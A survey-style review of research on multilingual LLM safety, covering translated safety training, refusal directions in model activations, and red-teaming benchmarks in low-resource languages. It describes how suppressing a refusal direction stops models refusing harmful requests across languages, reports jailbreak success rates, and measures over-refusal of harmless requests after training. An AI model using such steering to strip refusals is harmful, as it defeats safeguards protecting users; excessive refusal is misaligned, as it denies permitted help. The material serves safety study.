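The most thorough way to get multilingual examples is to have people write and check them. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues did this for *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), which Krasnodębska and colleagues credit with the first human-annotated collection of adversarial prompts across eight languages. The study compared preference training with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and varied the proportion of safety examples. It also separated "global" harms from "local" ones. Lucas and colleagues later adopted this distinction and gave caste-based slurs as an example of a local harm. Several later projects try to get some of this coverage without hiring annotators for every language.

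The simplest way to make multilingual safety training data is to translate an English dataset. Al Sahili (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, a small five-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and wrote its reasoning in the user's language. The training set was STAR-1, about 1,000 examples that teach a model to reason about safety before it refuses.

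Al Sahili compared the untrained model with three versions: one trained on the English examples, one on translated requests with English reasoning, and one on translated requests with translated reasoning. The tests covered English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. The figures are the average percentages of safe answers on two sets of harmful requests.

| Training | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
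| None | 37.4 | 57.0 |
| English only | 66.0 | 75.4 |
| Translated requests, English reasoning | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Translated requests and reasoning | 82.6 | 84.2 |

Translating the requests accounts for most of the improvement over English-only training, although Al Sahili emphasises the translated reasoning. Translating the reasoning as well, instead of leaving it in English, added only 2.1 and 1.0 points, which may be due to chance in a project this small. The results are therefore compatible with English remaining the language of reasoning. Hindi did not always follow the overall pattern. An automated judge scored every answer, and the project did not measure false refusals.

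The fully translated version often did better than the English-only one on English requests too. If larger studies confirmed this, a developer would have a reason to train in several languages even if most of its users wrote in English.

**Self-distillation from English.** Qin and colleagues train a model to match its own English behaviour in other languages, so they need translated requests but no example answers. They applied the method to four Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The tests covered all ten languages in MultiJail, six of which were not used in the safety training.

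Their results show that conventional methods can fail on languages not seen in training. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to 22.22 per cent of requests in Bengali, 19.68 per cent in Javanese and 94.92 per cent in Swahili. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the Bengali rate to 8.89 per cent, but the Swahili rate barely changed, at 96.19 per cent, and the Javanese rate rose to 35.87 per cent. Preference training changed the Swahili rate just as little. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured a Swahili rate of 62.86 per cent for the same model on the same test set, so the level depends heavily on how researchers run and score the test.

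Qin and colleagues report that self-distillation consistently outperformed conventional methods, including on languages outside the training set, and preserved the models' general abilities. They had GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 rescore the answers to check for bias in the original judge, GPT-4o, and the ranking of the methods was consistent. These findings support using English as a teacher in training but not at run time. The method still depends on the teacher recognising the harm, so it is unlikely to help with insults that the model doesn't recognise.

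A well-aligned model may refuse to translate harmful requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes a way to avoid this. A model replaces the words that make an English request harmful with labelled blanks, such as one for an illicit substance. It translates the now harmless template and then fills the blanks in the target language, using harmful words to create requests that the model being trained should refuse and harmless words to create ones it should answer. A third version uses local groups, events or institutions from a "cultural card", a list that a language model generates for each language.

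The team built its training data by expanding 2,500 English requests into 44 languages, and a separate test set by expanding 200 English requests into 60 languages. It first used supervised fine-tuning, with general instruction data mixed in, and then preference training. The table shows four instruction-tuned models before and after both stages. Attack success and false refusals are averages on the 60-language test, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. All figures are percentages.

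| Model | Attack success, before → after | False refusals, before → after | GSM8K score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

All four models became safer, almost as much in languages absent from the training data as in those it included. Both Apertus models refused fewer harmless requests, while Olmo refused far more. On OR-Bench, another test of false refusals, Llama's rate rose from 4.6 to 24.8 per cent. All four models lost at least 6 points in mathematics, which the team suspects may be due to the quality of the general data they mixed in.

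The main experiment compares each model with the same model before multilingual safety training, so it cannot show how much of the improvement English examples alone would have produced. The models also did well in unseen languages, and if training carries over from 44 languages to others, some of the benefit might also have carried over from English.

When the researchers kept the wording fixed and changed only the words in the blanks, local and generic versions succeeded about equally often as attacks, but fewer than half of the behaviours they exposed were common to both. Training on translated requests alone would therefore miss some of these weaknesses. Native and fluent speakers of 11 languages rated the prompts 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit and agreed with 91 per cent of the harmful labels. However, English still determines much of the content. Each harmful request keeps the label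 of its English original, even if a local name makes the request more serious.

*Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) used text that speakers had already written in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, with influences from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The study turned posts from a Singaporean forum and Singapore-based Reddit communities into requests. It then trained SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted for Southeast Asian languages, on 25,000 examples, half safe and half unsafe. GPT-4o wrote the refusals with the help of a list of harmful Singlish terms, so the training data comes close to native safety training in its requests, but not in its answers.

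The best version combined supervised fine-tuning with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. Toxic answers to unsafe requests fell from 50.5 to 8.7 per cent, and refusals of those requests rose from 9.3 to 99.6 per cent. False refusals rose only from 0.2 to 1.0 per cent. On ToxiGen, a separate test of toxic statements about minority groups, toxic answers fell from 19.5 to 5.9 per cent.

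The abstract reports a 99 per cent reduction in Singlish toxicity, but a fall from 50.5 to 8.7 is a reduction of about 83 per cent. The figure of 8.7 may be too high, because if the model refused 99.6 per cent of the unsafe requests, the toxicity classifier must have flagged many of the refusals.

When Lim and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization alone, with pairs for unsafe requests only, their model refused 69.4 per cent of harmless requests. Fine-tuning it first on both harmless and unsafe requests reduced this to 24.0 per cent. RefusEU has no harmless requests either, and Krasnodębska and colleagues also used Direct Preference Optimization. Their low attack success rates may therefore partly reflect models that had become too ready to refuse.

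Lim and colleagues compared training methods but did not compare Singlish examples with standard English ones. Singlish is also a favourable case because it shares much of its vocabulary with English, the language the model knows best. The study shows that a government technology agency, where most of the team works, can turn existing local text into effective safety data. It is less certain that this would work for a language with few online forums.

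### Whether safety training comes too late

Lucas and colleagues argue that none of these later steps can make up for weak pre-training in low-resource languages. Their main evidence concerns the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They give an accuracy of 63 to 66 per cent for high-resource languages and 49 to 50 per cent for low-resource ones, which is about what a model would get by guessing between two answers. A reward model that is guessing gives reinforcement learning no useful signal. They call training after pre-training "structurally ineffective" for these languages and propose adding safety earlier, which they say reduces harm by 78 to 89 per cent.

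They credit the reward-model figure to *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a study of multilingual safety training, and M-RewardBench, a 2025 benchmark for reward models, but acknowledge that it rests mainly on the 2024 study and needs independent replication. Shen, Tan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on an English safety dataset that they had machine-translated. They tested five high-resource languages, including English, and five low-resource ones: Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu.

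The table shows how often the models' answers were harmful, excluding irrelevant answers. The chat model is Meta's own safety-trained version. Meta had not disclosed which languages its safety data was in.

| Model | High-resource languages (%) | Low-resource languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 without safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 |
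| Meta's chat model | 35.6 | 57.0 |

Before safety training, the model was almost equally unsafe in high-resource and low-resource languages. Every kind of safety training helped more in the high-resource languages, so the gap opened during that training. Shen and colleagues trace the cause to pre-training, where the model had seen little text in the low-resource languages. A model that cannot understand a request in Kamba will not reliably recognise that it should refuse. They also found that Meta's chat model gave a relevant response to 90.8 per cent of requests in high-resource languages but only 36.8 per cent in low-resource ones, which supports this explanation.

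The reinforcement learning results are weaker evidence. When Shen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model, harmful answers became more common in both groups of languages, rising from 57.4 to 66.0 per cent even in the high-resource group. The reward model was supposedly better than chance in that group, so its accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. Translation may also have contributed, because a 1.3-billion-parameter model translated the preference data, and errors in Kamba or Igbo could have hidden which of two answers was better. A reward model trained on such data might do badly even if pre-training had been adequate.

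Lucas and colleagues repeat some of these results inaccurately. For high-resource languages, they give the same reductions as Shen and colleagues, 44.8, 23.0 and 14.4 points, but the rates before and after training imply 41.8, 20.0 and 11.4. The corrected figures narrow the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages but don't close it. In their main text, Lucas and colleagues also attribute the 2.4-point improvement from reinforcement learning in low-resource languages to a different paper, although their own table credits it to Shen and colleagues.

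Even if the reward-model figure is right, it applies only to training that uses a reward model, which supervised fine-tuning, Direct Preference Optimization and self-distillation do not. In the RefusEU experiment, balanced preference training lowered the 70B model's attack success rate in low-resource languages from 68.69 to 0.77 per cent. This result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that training after pre-training must fail. But Latvian and Slovenian have much more digital text than Kamba, and Llama 3.1 is newer than Llama 2, so success in European languages does not show that the same training would work in the languages that concern Lucas and colleagues most.

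Lucas and colleagues tested 20 guard models on 50 dialects of English. Without further training, the most accurate model, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 82.8 per cent of texts correctly in standard American English and an average of 67.1 per cent across the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples brought accuracy to 97.4 per cent and reduced the overall gap to at most 0.2 points. Lucas and colleagues stress that a difference of 5.6 to 6.4 points in missed harmful texts remained for six dialect communities, which is a real problem for those speakers. Even so, the experiment mostly shows later training closing a gap, and it covers only varieties of English, the language that dominates pre-training.

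Lucas and colleagues take their figure of 78 to 89 per cent from Üstün and colleagues' 2024 paper on the Aya model. They describe the technique, safety context distillation, as an intervention during pre-training. But the Aya paper's title calls the model "instruction finetuned", and instruction fine-tuning takes place after pre-training. If the safety distillation was part of that stage, the best result Lucas and colleagues cite for early intervention would come from the later training they consider ineffective. Their table also lists the Aya result beside reductions in percentage points from Shen and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2. The models and tests differed, so the comparison cannot show that an earlier start caused the larger improvement.

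## Evidence from inside the models

Test scores show how often a model answers harmful requests in Bengali, but not why. Researchers can look for the reason in models whose internal activity they can inspect. For English pivoting, they need to know whether a model's internal representation of harm is shared across all languages or works mainly in English.

If a model's representation of harm is shared across languages, English safety training could be enough for a long time without translation, provided that Bengali requests activate that representation strongly enough. If the representation is tied to English, Bengali requests will need translation until the model has learned about harm from Bengali examples. Most of the evidence from 2026 fits a third possibility, that the representation is shared among languages the model knows well and weakens in those it knows badly.

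### How researchers look for a shared direction

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Researchers average the activations for a set of harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. They score a request by how far its activation lies along that direction.

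Arditi and colleagues showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Zhao and colleagues later found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

The simplest way to check whether two languages share a direction is to calculate one for each and measure the angle between them. Cosine similarity is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, on English requests and test it on Bengali ones. They usually score the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

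Both methods show only correlations, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Researchers test whether a direction affects behaviour by strengthening or suppressing it while the model answers and counting how many refusals change.

### The case for a shared direction

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 models prompts in other languages and decoded the middle layers as though they were the output. The English word for the answer often appeared there before the later layers produced the word in the right language. They concluded that the concepts in the middle layers lie closer to English than to other languages. Schut and colleagues argued similarly in 2025 that models make key decisions in a space closest to English.

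Xinpeng Wang and colleagues applied the idea to safety in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025). They introduced PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless requests machine-translated from English into 13 languages. When they suppressed the English refusal direction, models stopped refusing in the other languages too. Directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai worked almost as well. They attributed the remaining gap between languages to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. However, Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the set.

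The closest 2026 evidence for the running example of Bengali comes from *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026), which studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages. The study paired harmful requests with similar harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle of the network, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. The English direction was stronger, with a length of 37.4 compared with 22 to 25 for the others.

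Sarvam-30B's handling of harm became more language-specific in later layers. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts most closely associated with harm in each language. In the middle of the network, each Indian language shared five to seven of its ten experts with English, but at the last layer it shared at most two.

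Strengthening the harm direction at every step of the answer led the model to refuse 65 per cent of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, along with 4 per cent of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same strength led it to refuse only about 13 per cent of the harmful requests. This is good evidence that the model had the information it needed to refuse but did not use it enough, much as *ACTR* found with written reasoning. However, the paper defines a separate harm direction for each language, so the test does not show that the English direction alone would have worked as well in Bengali.

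The model was built for India but still seems to do much of its safety work through English. When it answered in Indian languages, 90 to 95 per cent of the characters in its reasoning were in Latin script. By the middle layers, English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" could be decoded from its activations.

### Where sharing weakens

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended PolyRefuse to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model answered 4.9 per cent of harmful requests in English, 24.7 per cent in Belarusian, 87.9 per cent in Bashkir and 92.0 per cent in Tajik.

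When Ivanova strengthened the English direction, the share of harmful requests answered fell to 1 per cent in Belarusian, 41 per cent in Bashkir and 43 per cent in Tajik. Suppressing it removed nearly all the refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, so even the few refusals in these languages depended on something shared with English.

Transfer the other way was weaker. Suppressing the Belarusian direction made the model answer 93 per cent of harmful requests in English, but suppressing the Bashkir direction left the English rate almost unchanged, at 5.9 per cent. Suppressing the Tajik direction raised the share of harmful requests answered from 4.9 to 33.2 per cent in English and from 24.7 to 71.9 per cent in Belarusian. Ivanova's conclusion that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably changes refusals in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik. Some of the Tajik effect could be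 general disruption, which a comparison with random directions would help to measure.

Ivanova took every direction from layer 30, but Bashkir's direction was most similar to English's at around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's at around layers 20 to 25. A study of only one layer can therefore underestimate how much two languages share. Another weakness is that Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native proficiency in any of them.

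In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) covered more languages and also asked whether refusal depends on a single direction. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B in 18 languages. They paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one that had the same sentence structure. In one pair, the harmful request is for a letter inciting violence against a group, and the harmless one is for a letter encouraging peace and support towards it.

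They fitted five directions at right angles to one another, choosing them to separate harmful from harmless requests in English and, where possible, in other languages. Only the first direction transferred to other languages. In Qwen, harmful requests scored 9.7 points above harmless ones along it in English and 5.3 points above on average in the other languages. In Aya the figures were 6.1 and 3.8, and in Llama 2.8 and 0.75. Along the other four directions, the difference outside English was close to zero or negative. This may be partly because the later directions had to be at right angles to the first, so they could capture only what the first had missed. The result still suggests that a developer who strengthens several English refusal directions at once could make the model less safe in other languages.

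In the lowest-resource group (Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese), even the first direction hardly separated the two kinds of request. The model may represent harm in another direction, or it may not represent it clearly at all. Separate probes that Ifebi and colleagues trained for each language help distinguish these possibilities. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes performed close to chance in the later layers, so the information seems to have been weak. In Swahili, the first direction also failed, but the language's own probes reached at least 0.85, so the model apparently held information about harm that the English direction missed.

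This part of *Minionese* measures activations but does not intervene on them. Its twin prompts are also easier to tell apart than they look, because words such as "violence" and "peace" distinguish them. A good score in Swahili may therefore reflect recognition of a few familiar words more than an understanding of the request.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) makes the strongest case that models recognise harm but don't act on it. It extends PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tests Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9 per cent in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

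They calculated a harm direction from the ten high-resource languages together. Harmful requests generally scored higher than harmless ones along this direction, even in the low-resource languages, and the AUROC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages. But harmful requests in the low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the level at which the models tended to refuse. In Qwen and Gemma, suppressing the pooled direction removed more refusals than suppressing the direction taken from English alone, so the sense of harm they describe is not purely English.

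They then used the harm direction to correct the models' refusals. A small classifier used each request's activations to classify it as harmful or harmless. The method strengthened the harm direction for requests classified as harmful and suppressed it for the rest. The team calibrated the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. Refusals of harmful requests in those languages rose from 43.9 to 67.2 per cent, while false refusals rose only from 9.9 to 12.7 per cent.

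This intervention shows that many failures can be repaired without changing the weights. The paper concludes that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures. This is a weaker claim than the title implies, since the intervention does not show that recognition was intact. All the harmless requests came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions that differ from the harmful ones in topic and style, so a classifier could separate the two sets by those differences without detecting harm.

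Balani and Panda (2026) tested this weakness directly in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained probes on English and applied them to nine other languages, first with Alpaca as the harmless set and then with XSTest's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, like the question about killing rats. The table gives AUROC scores for some of the languages.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B: ordinary harmless requests | Qwen2.5-7B: look-alike requests | Aya-Expanse-8B: ordinary harmless requests | Aya-Expanse-8B: look-alike requests |
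|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The probes seem to work in nearly every language when the harmless requests are ordinary ones. In Amharic, however, they do little better than chance on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. This casts doubt on the low rate of false refusals that Aziz and colleagues report, because their tests contained few such requests.

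Bad translation is one possible cause. Many of XSTest's harmless requests depend on double meanings in English, such as "killing" a computer process, which the small model used to translate them may have lost. Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and found the Telugu and Vietnamese versions about equally close to the originals. Yet the score for Telugu in Qwen fell by 0.208, compared with 0.019 for Vietnamese. This suggests that bad translation isn't the whole cause, although a sentence can lose its double meaning in translation and still come back into English almost word for word.

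The analysis also covered how the models split words into tokens. Qwen used 8.19 tokens in Telugu for each English word, compared with 1.07 in Mandarin. After the analysis controlled for this and translation quality, a language's resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect. With only nine languages, the study can't separate these causes.

The comparison is less controlled than the paper's title suggests, because the harmful requests changed along with the harmless ones. The probes were trained only on English, so their failure in Amharic shows that the English pattern doesn't transfer well, but the model could still represent harm in Amharic in a way that an Amharic probe would find. The study also did not intervene on the models.

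### Do the action-failure study and LoDNA conflict?

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Aziz and colleagues. It introduces LoDNA, a dataset in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili based on Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline. LoDNA has a literal and a localised version of each harmful request. Native speakers corrected a Google translation to produce the literal version, and rewrote the request as people in their community would phrase it to produce the localised one. The two versions sometimes differ only slightly. In one Swahili request about opening a fake bank account, the only change is a different word for "fake".

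The team measured how much of the English refusal direction remained in each language. For English they subtracted the average activation of safe requests from that of unsafe ones, giving r_en, and they did the same in the other language to get r_ℓ. The retained share is

R = 100 × (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en).

R is 100 per cent if the other language reproduces the English direction at full strength, and 0 if the two directions are at right angles. It is negative if harmful requests score lower than harmless ones on the English direction. Across Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, R was below 10 per cent in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27 per cent.

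The two studies share two models and two languages. The table compares their results, in percentages. The repaired figures are for the version calibrated with 32 examples of each kind.

| Model and language | Harmful requests refused, Aziz and colleagues | Refused after repair, Aziz and colleagues | English signal retained, literal, Oppong and colleagues | English signal retained, localised, Oppong and colleagues |
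|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Swahili | 22.9 | 56.6 | −1.06 | −2.26 |
| Qwen, Amharic | 4.4 | 32.2 | −1.22 | 0.49 |
| Llama, Swahili | 38.6 | 53.7 | 27.31 | 27.73 |
| Llama, Amharic | 9.8 | 32.3 | −7.44 | −7.59 |

The findings disagree partly because R depends on the size of the signal, while AUROC depends only on how it ranks requests. A signal with a tenth of its English strength could still rank nearly every harmful request above nearly every harmless one, which would match the lower scores Aziz and colleagues found. Llama in Swahili also has both the highest R and the highest refusal rate of the four cases.

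The negative values, which mean that harmful requests in Amharic scored lower on average than harmless ones, are harder to reconcile with the finding by Aziz and colleagues that harmful requests tended to score higher. Both results are very unlikely to hold for the same requests. The choice of layer doesn't explain the difference in Qwen, because the two teams used adjacent layers, 15 and 16.

The most likely cause is the choice of harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues translated the same requests into every language. Oppong and colleagues took theirs from four sources, one each for English, Twi and Amharic, and a fourth for both Hausa and Swahili. Their measure therefore mixes the difference between harmful and harmless requests with differences between datasets. This could push R towards zero or below it even if the model represented harm the same way in both languages. The two teams also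 used different harmful requests, and Do-Not-Answer contains some fairly mild ones, such as asking the model to prescribe antidepressants.

The studies' conclusions therefore conflict more than their evidence does. LoDNA does not show that the English signal is missing in Amharic or Swahili, and the action-failure study did not test Twi or Hausa. Oppong and colleagues describe their findings as correlational.

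Oppong and colleagues' comparison of literal and localised requests is less affected by this problem, because both versions use the same harmless set. Localisation had no consistent effect. In Qwen, R fell from 0.97 to −2.20 per cent for Hausa but rose from −1.22 to 0.49 per cent for Amharic. The average probability that a model would begin with a standard refusal phrase was about 1 per cent for both versions. They report a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more between the two versions' directions and take this as a sign that the model understands both versions alike. But both directions are calculated by subtracting the same harmless average, so a high similarity is likely even if the model understands the two versions differently.

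The models' answers suggest that comprehension was often the problem. Qwen replied to some Twi requests in French and said the requests seemed to be in Wolof. Mistral agreed in Swahili to help find a buyer for stolen goods. The paper presents this as a case where the model understood the request but failed to refuse, yet the note beside the example says Mistral did not understand the literal version and had only a limited understanding of the localised one.

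### Better links to English or native data

The intervention results mostly support improving links to English or other high-resource languages. Strengthening an existing direction greatly increased refusals in Belarusian and in the Indian languages of Sarvam-30B, and increased them to a lesser extent in Bashkir and Tajik. For languages like these, English-as-teacher training is a reasonable choice because the model already has most of what it needs to detect harm.

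Even there, examples in the target language can help. Aziz and colleagues measured the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, where larger is better. In Llama, the gap averaged 26.6 points across the six low-resource languages before repair. Repair with only high-resource data reduced it to 19.0 points, while repair that also used the 32 examples of each kind raised it to 41.5. Those examples were machine-translated, so the result supports using a little data in every language, but not necessarily data written by native speakers.

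Strengthening the link between detecting harm and refusing also has limits. Of the harmful requests that Qwen still answered after the repair, the classifier had correctly identified 67.8 per cent as harmful, but strengthening the direction had not produced a refusal. In Gemma the share was only 6.3 per cent, and most of the remaining failures occurred because the classifier missed the harm. All of these experiments used open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, and the difference between Qwen and Gemma is a reason not to assume that larger models fail in the same way.

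The evidence that new data is needed is strongest in Yoruba and Zulu, where even probes trained on the language itself found little signal to strengthen. The evidence in Amharic is suggestive. These languages probably need more ordinary text in pre-training, along with examples that teach the difference between harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar. Until then, there is a clearer reason to use a run-time pivot in these languages than in Belarusian, because a separate translator doesn't rely on the model's own grasp of the language. But the translator needs to be good, and good translators are hard to find for these languages.

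Local harms are a separate problem because researchers derived nearly all of these directions from requests first written in English. Aziz and colleagues partly test this with IndoSafety, a benchmark that includes Indonesian harms written and checked by native speakers. Their classifier missed only about 3 per cent of the harmful region-specific requests. Even after the classifier had flagged these requests and the method had strengthened the harm direction, Llama answered 49.8 per cent of them, Qwen 39.4 per cent and Gemma 8.2 per cent. The models may therefore recognise more local harm than their answers suggest. However, the harmless requests again came from translated Alpaca instructions, so the classifier may have responded partly to differences in topic and style.

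## What safety scores in other languages measure and miss

A run-time pivot can mask the language gap, so a developer has to test the model with the pivot off to see whether the gap is closing. That works only if the test can distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one in Bengali, and the usual scores often can't.

### Averages and the worst language

Researchers commonly report multilingual safety as an average across languages, which can hide a low score in one of them. To show this, Yong and colleagues added each model's lowest score to the XSafety results that Wang and colleagues had published. The figures show the percentage of answers that were harmless, so higher is safer.

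| Model | English | Bengali | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 62.6 | 85.56 | 62.6 (Bengali) |
| PaLM 2 | 89.7 | 78.1 | 82.17 | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Llama 2 | 85.4 | – | 77.53 | 63.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 18.4 | 69.32 | 18.4 (Bengali) |

All four models are more than three years old, so the table is useful only as an illustration. Vicuna, an open chat model, was safer in English than PaLM 2 but gave unsafe answers to four in five Bengali requests. Yong and colleagues warn that Vicuna's average could create a false sense of safety, but it is the lowest of the four, so a developer comparing the models would have had some warning. ChatGPT and PaLM 2 are a better example, because ChatGPT's average is 3.4 points higher but its lowest score is 7.5 points below PaLM 2's.

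An average also depends on which languages it includes. Llama 2 has no result for Arabic or Bengali, two of Vicuna's three worst languages. Over the eight languages with results for both models, Vicuna averages 78.9 per cent and moves ahead of Llama 2.

Yong and colleagues recommend publishing the lowest score alongside the average, and exploring a separate safety threshold for each language to reflect its users and culture. The lowest score is a useful warning, but a developer deciding whether Bengali still needs an English pivot has to look at the Bengali score.

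### When the model does not understand the request

Even a safety score reported separately for Bengali can be misleading. An attack success rate counts only harmful answers, so a model asked for a fraud script gets the same score whether it refuses or replies with nonsense.

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, measured this effect in Yoruba and in Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. They prepared 400 harmful requests in English, adapting 172 from existing test sets and writing 228 for Nigerian settings. A native-speaking linguist corrected a machine translation of the requests into Yoruba, and a native speaker translated them into Pidgin. Two native speakers per language then judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it showed that the model understood the request.

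The table gives the results for English and Yoruba as percentages of all requests. The annotators scored a sample of about 120 answers for each model in each language, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

| Model | English: attack success | English: refused | Yoruba: attack success | Yoruba: refused | Yoruba: understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 13 | 34 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
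| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 21 | 11 | 0 | 8 |
| Aya 101 | 60 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 38 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 | 47 | 41 | 1 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 69 | 6 | 55 | 92 |

Qwen3 had the lowest attack success rate of any model in Yoruba, far below its own rate in English, but it understood only 8 per cent of the Yoruba requests and refused only 1 per cent. In Pidgin, where it understood 87 per cent, its attack success rate was 28 per cent, more than double the English rate. Gemini's low rate in Yoruba is more convincing evidence of safety because the model understood most of the requests and refused over half of them.

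The comprehension scores may be too low for models that refuse often. Annotators judged that GPT-4o mini understood 72 per cent of requests in Yoruba but only 50 per cent in English, which is hard to believe. It refused almost half of the English requests, and the annotators may not have counted a short refusal as evidence of understanding. This matters less in Yoruba, where most of the models rarely refused.

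A separate comprehension test can show whether a model understands a harmful request. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) asked models to summarise in English the goal of each harmful request. Four small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, identified 99.2 per cent of the goals when the requests were in English, but only 10.0 to 48.4 per cent when they were in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole.

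In the main experiment, each harmful request included the address of a web page that would help the user carry it out. The model could decline to fetch the page, or fetch it and then refuse to help. When the small models fetched the page, the share of harmful answers fell from 64.3 per cent in English to an average of 52.7 per cent in those four languages. Refusals stayed at about 25 per cent of answers while unusable answers rose from an estimated 8.2 to 22.0 per cent, so the drop did not come from the models being more careful.

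In a related experiment, Nawal and colleagues had models answer English requests in another language, then examined the answers labelled non-harmful. Only 40.0 per cent of the small models' non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi were real refusals, and only 17.9 per cent in Igbo and Swahili. For the six larger models, the share was 70 to 91 per cent in each of these languages. Incomprehension therefore seems to be counted as safety mainly in weaker models, although another model sorted the answers and no human checked the results.

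The larger commercial models had a different fault, which a score for final answers would only partly reveal. They fetched the page for 39.1 per cent of harmful requests in English and 70.9 per cent in the four lower-resource languages. After fetching, they also gave harmful answers more often outside English. Across both steps, 17.7 per cent of all English requests ended in a harmful answer, compared with 28.2 to 55.3 per cent in the six other languages.

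These results make it harder to compare a system with and without its pivot. If a good translator turned the Yoruba requests into English, Qwen3's attack success rate would probably rise from 1 per cent towards 13, because the model could now understand them. A developer who looked only at that rate would conclude that the pivot had made the system less safe. The same translator would probably lower GPT-4o mini's rate from 41 per cent towards 18.

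Safety tests treat unusable answers differently. *AfriGuard* (2026) tells its judge to give a low safety rating to any answer that is harmless only because it is incoherent or misses the point. *TukaBench* (2026), which covers African languages, counts successful attacks and off-target answers separately and recommends reporting both. Igbo had many more off-target answers than Chichewa, although both are in the benchmark's lowest-resource group. Separate counts are more useful for decisions about English pivoting because translation can help a model that doesn't understand Igbo, while a model that understands a harmful request and complies needs better safety training.

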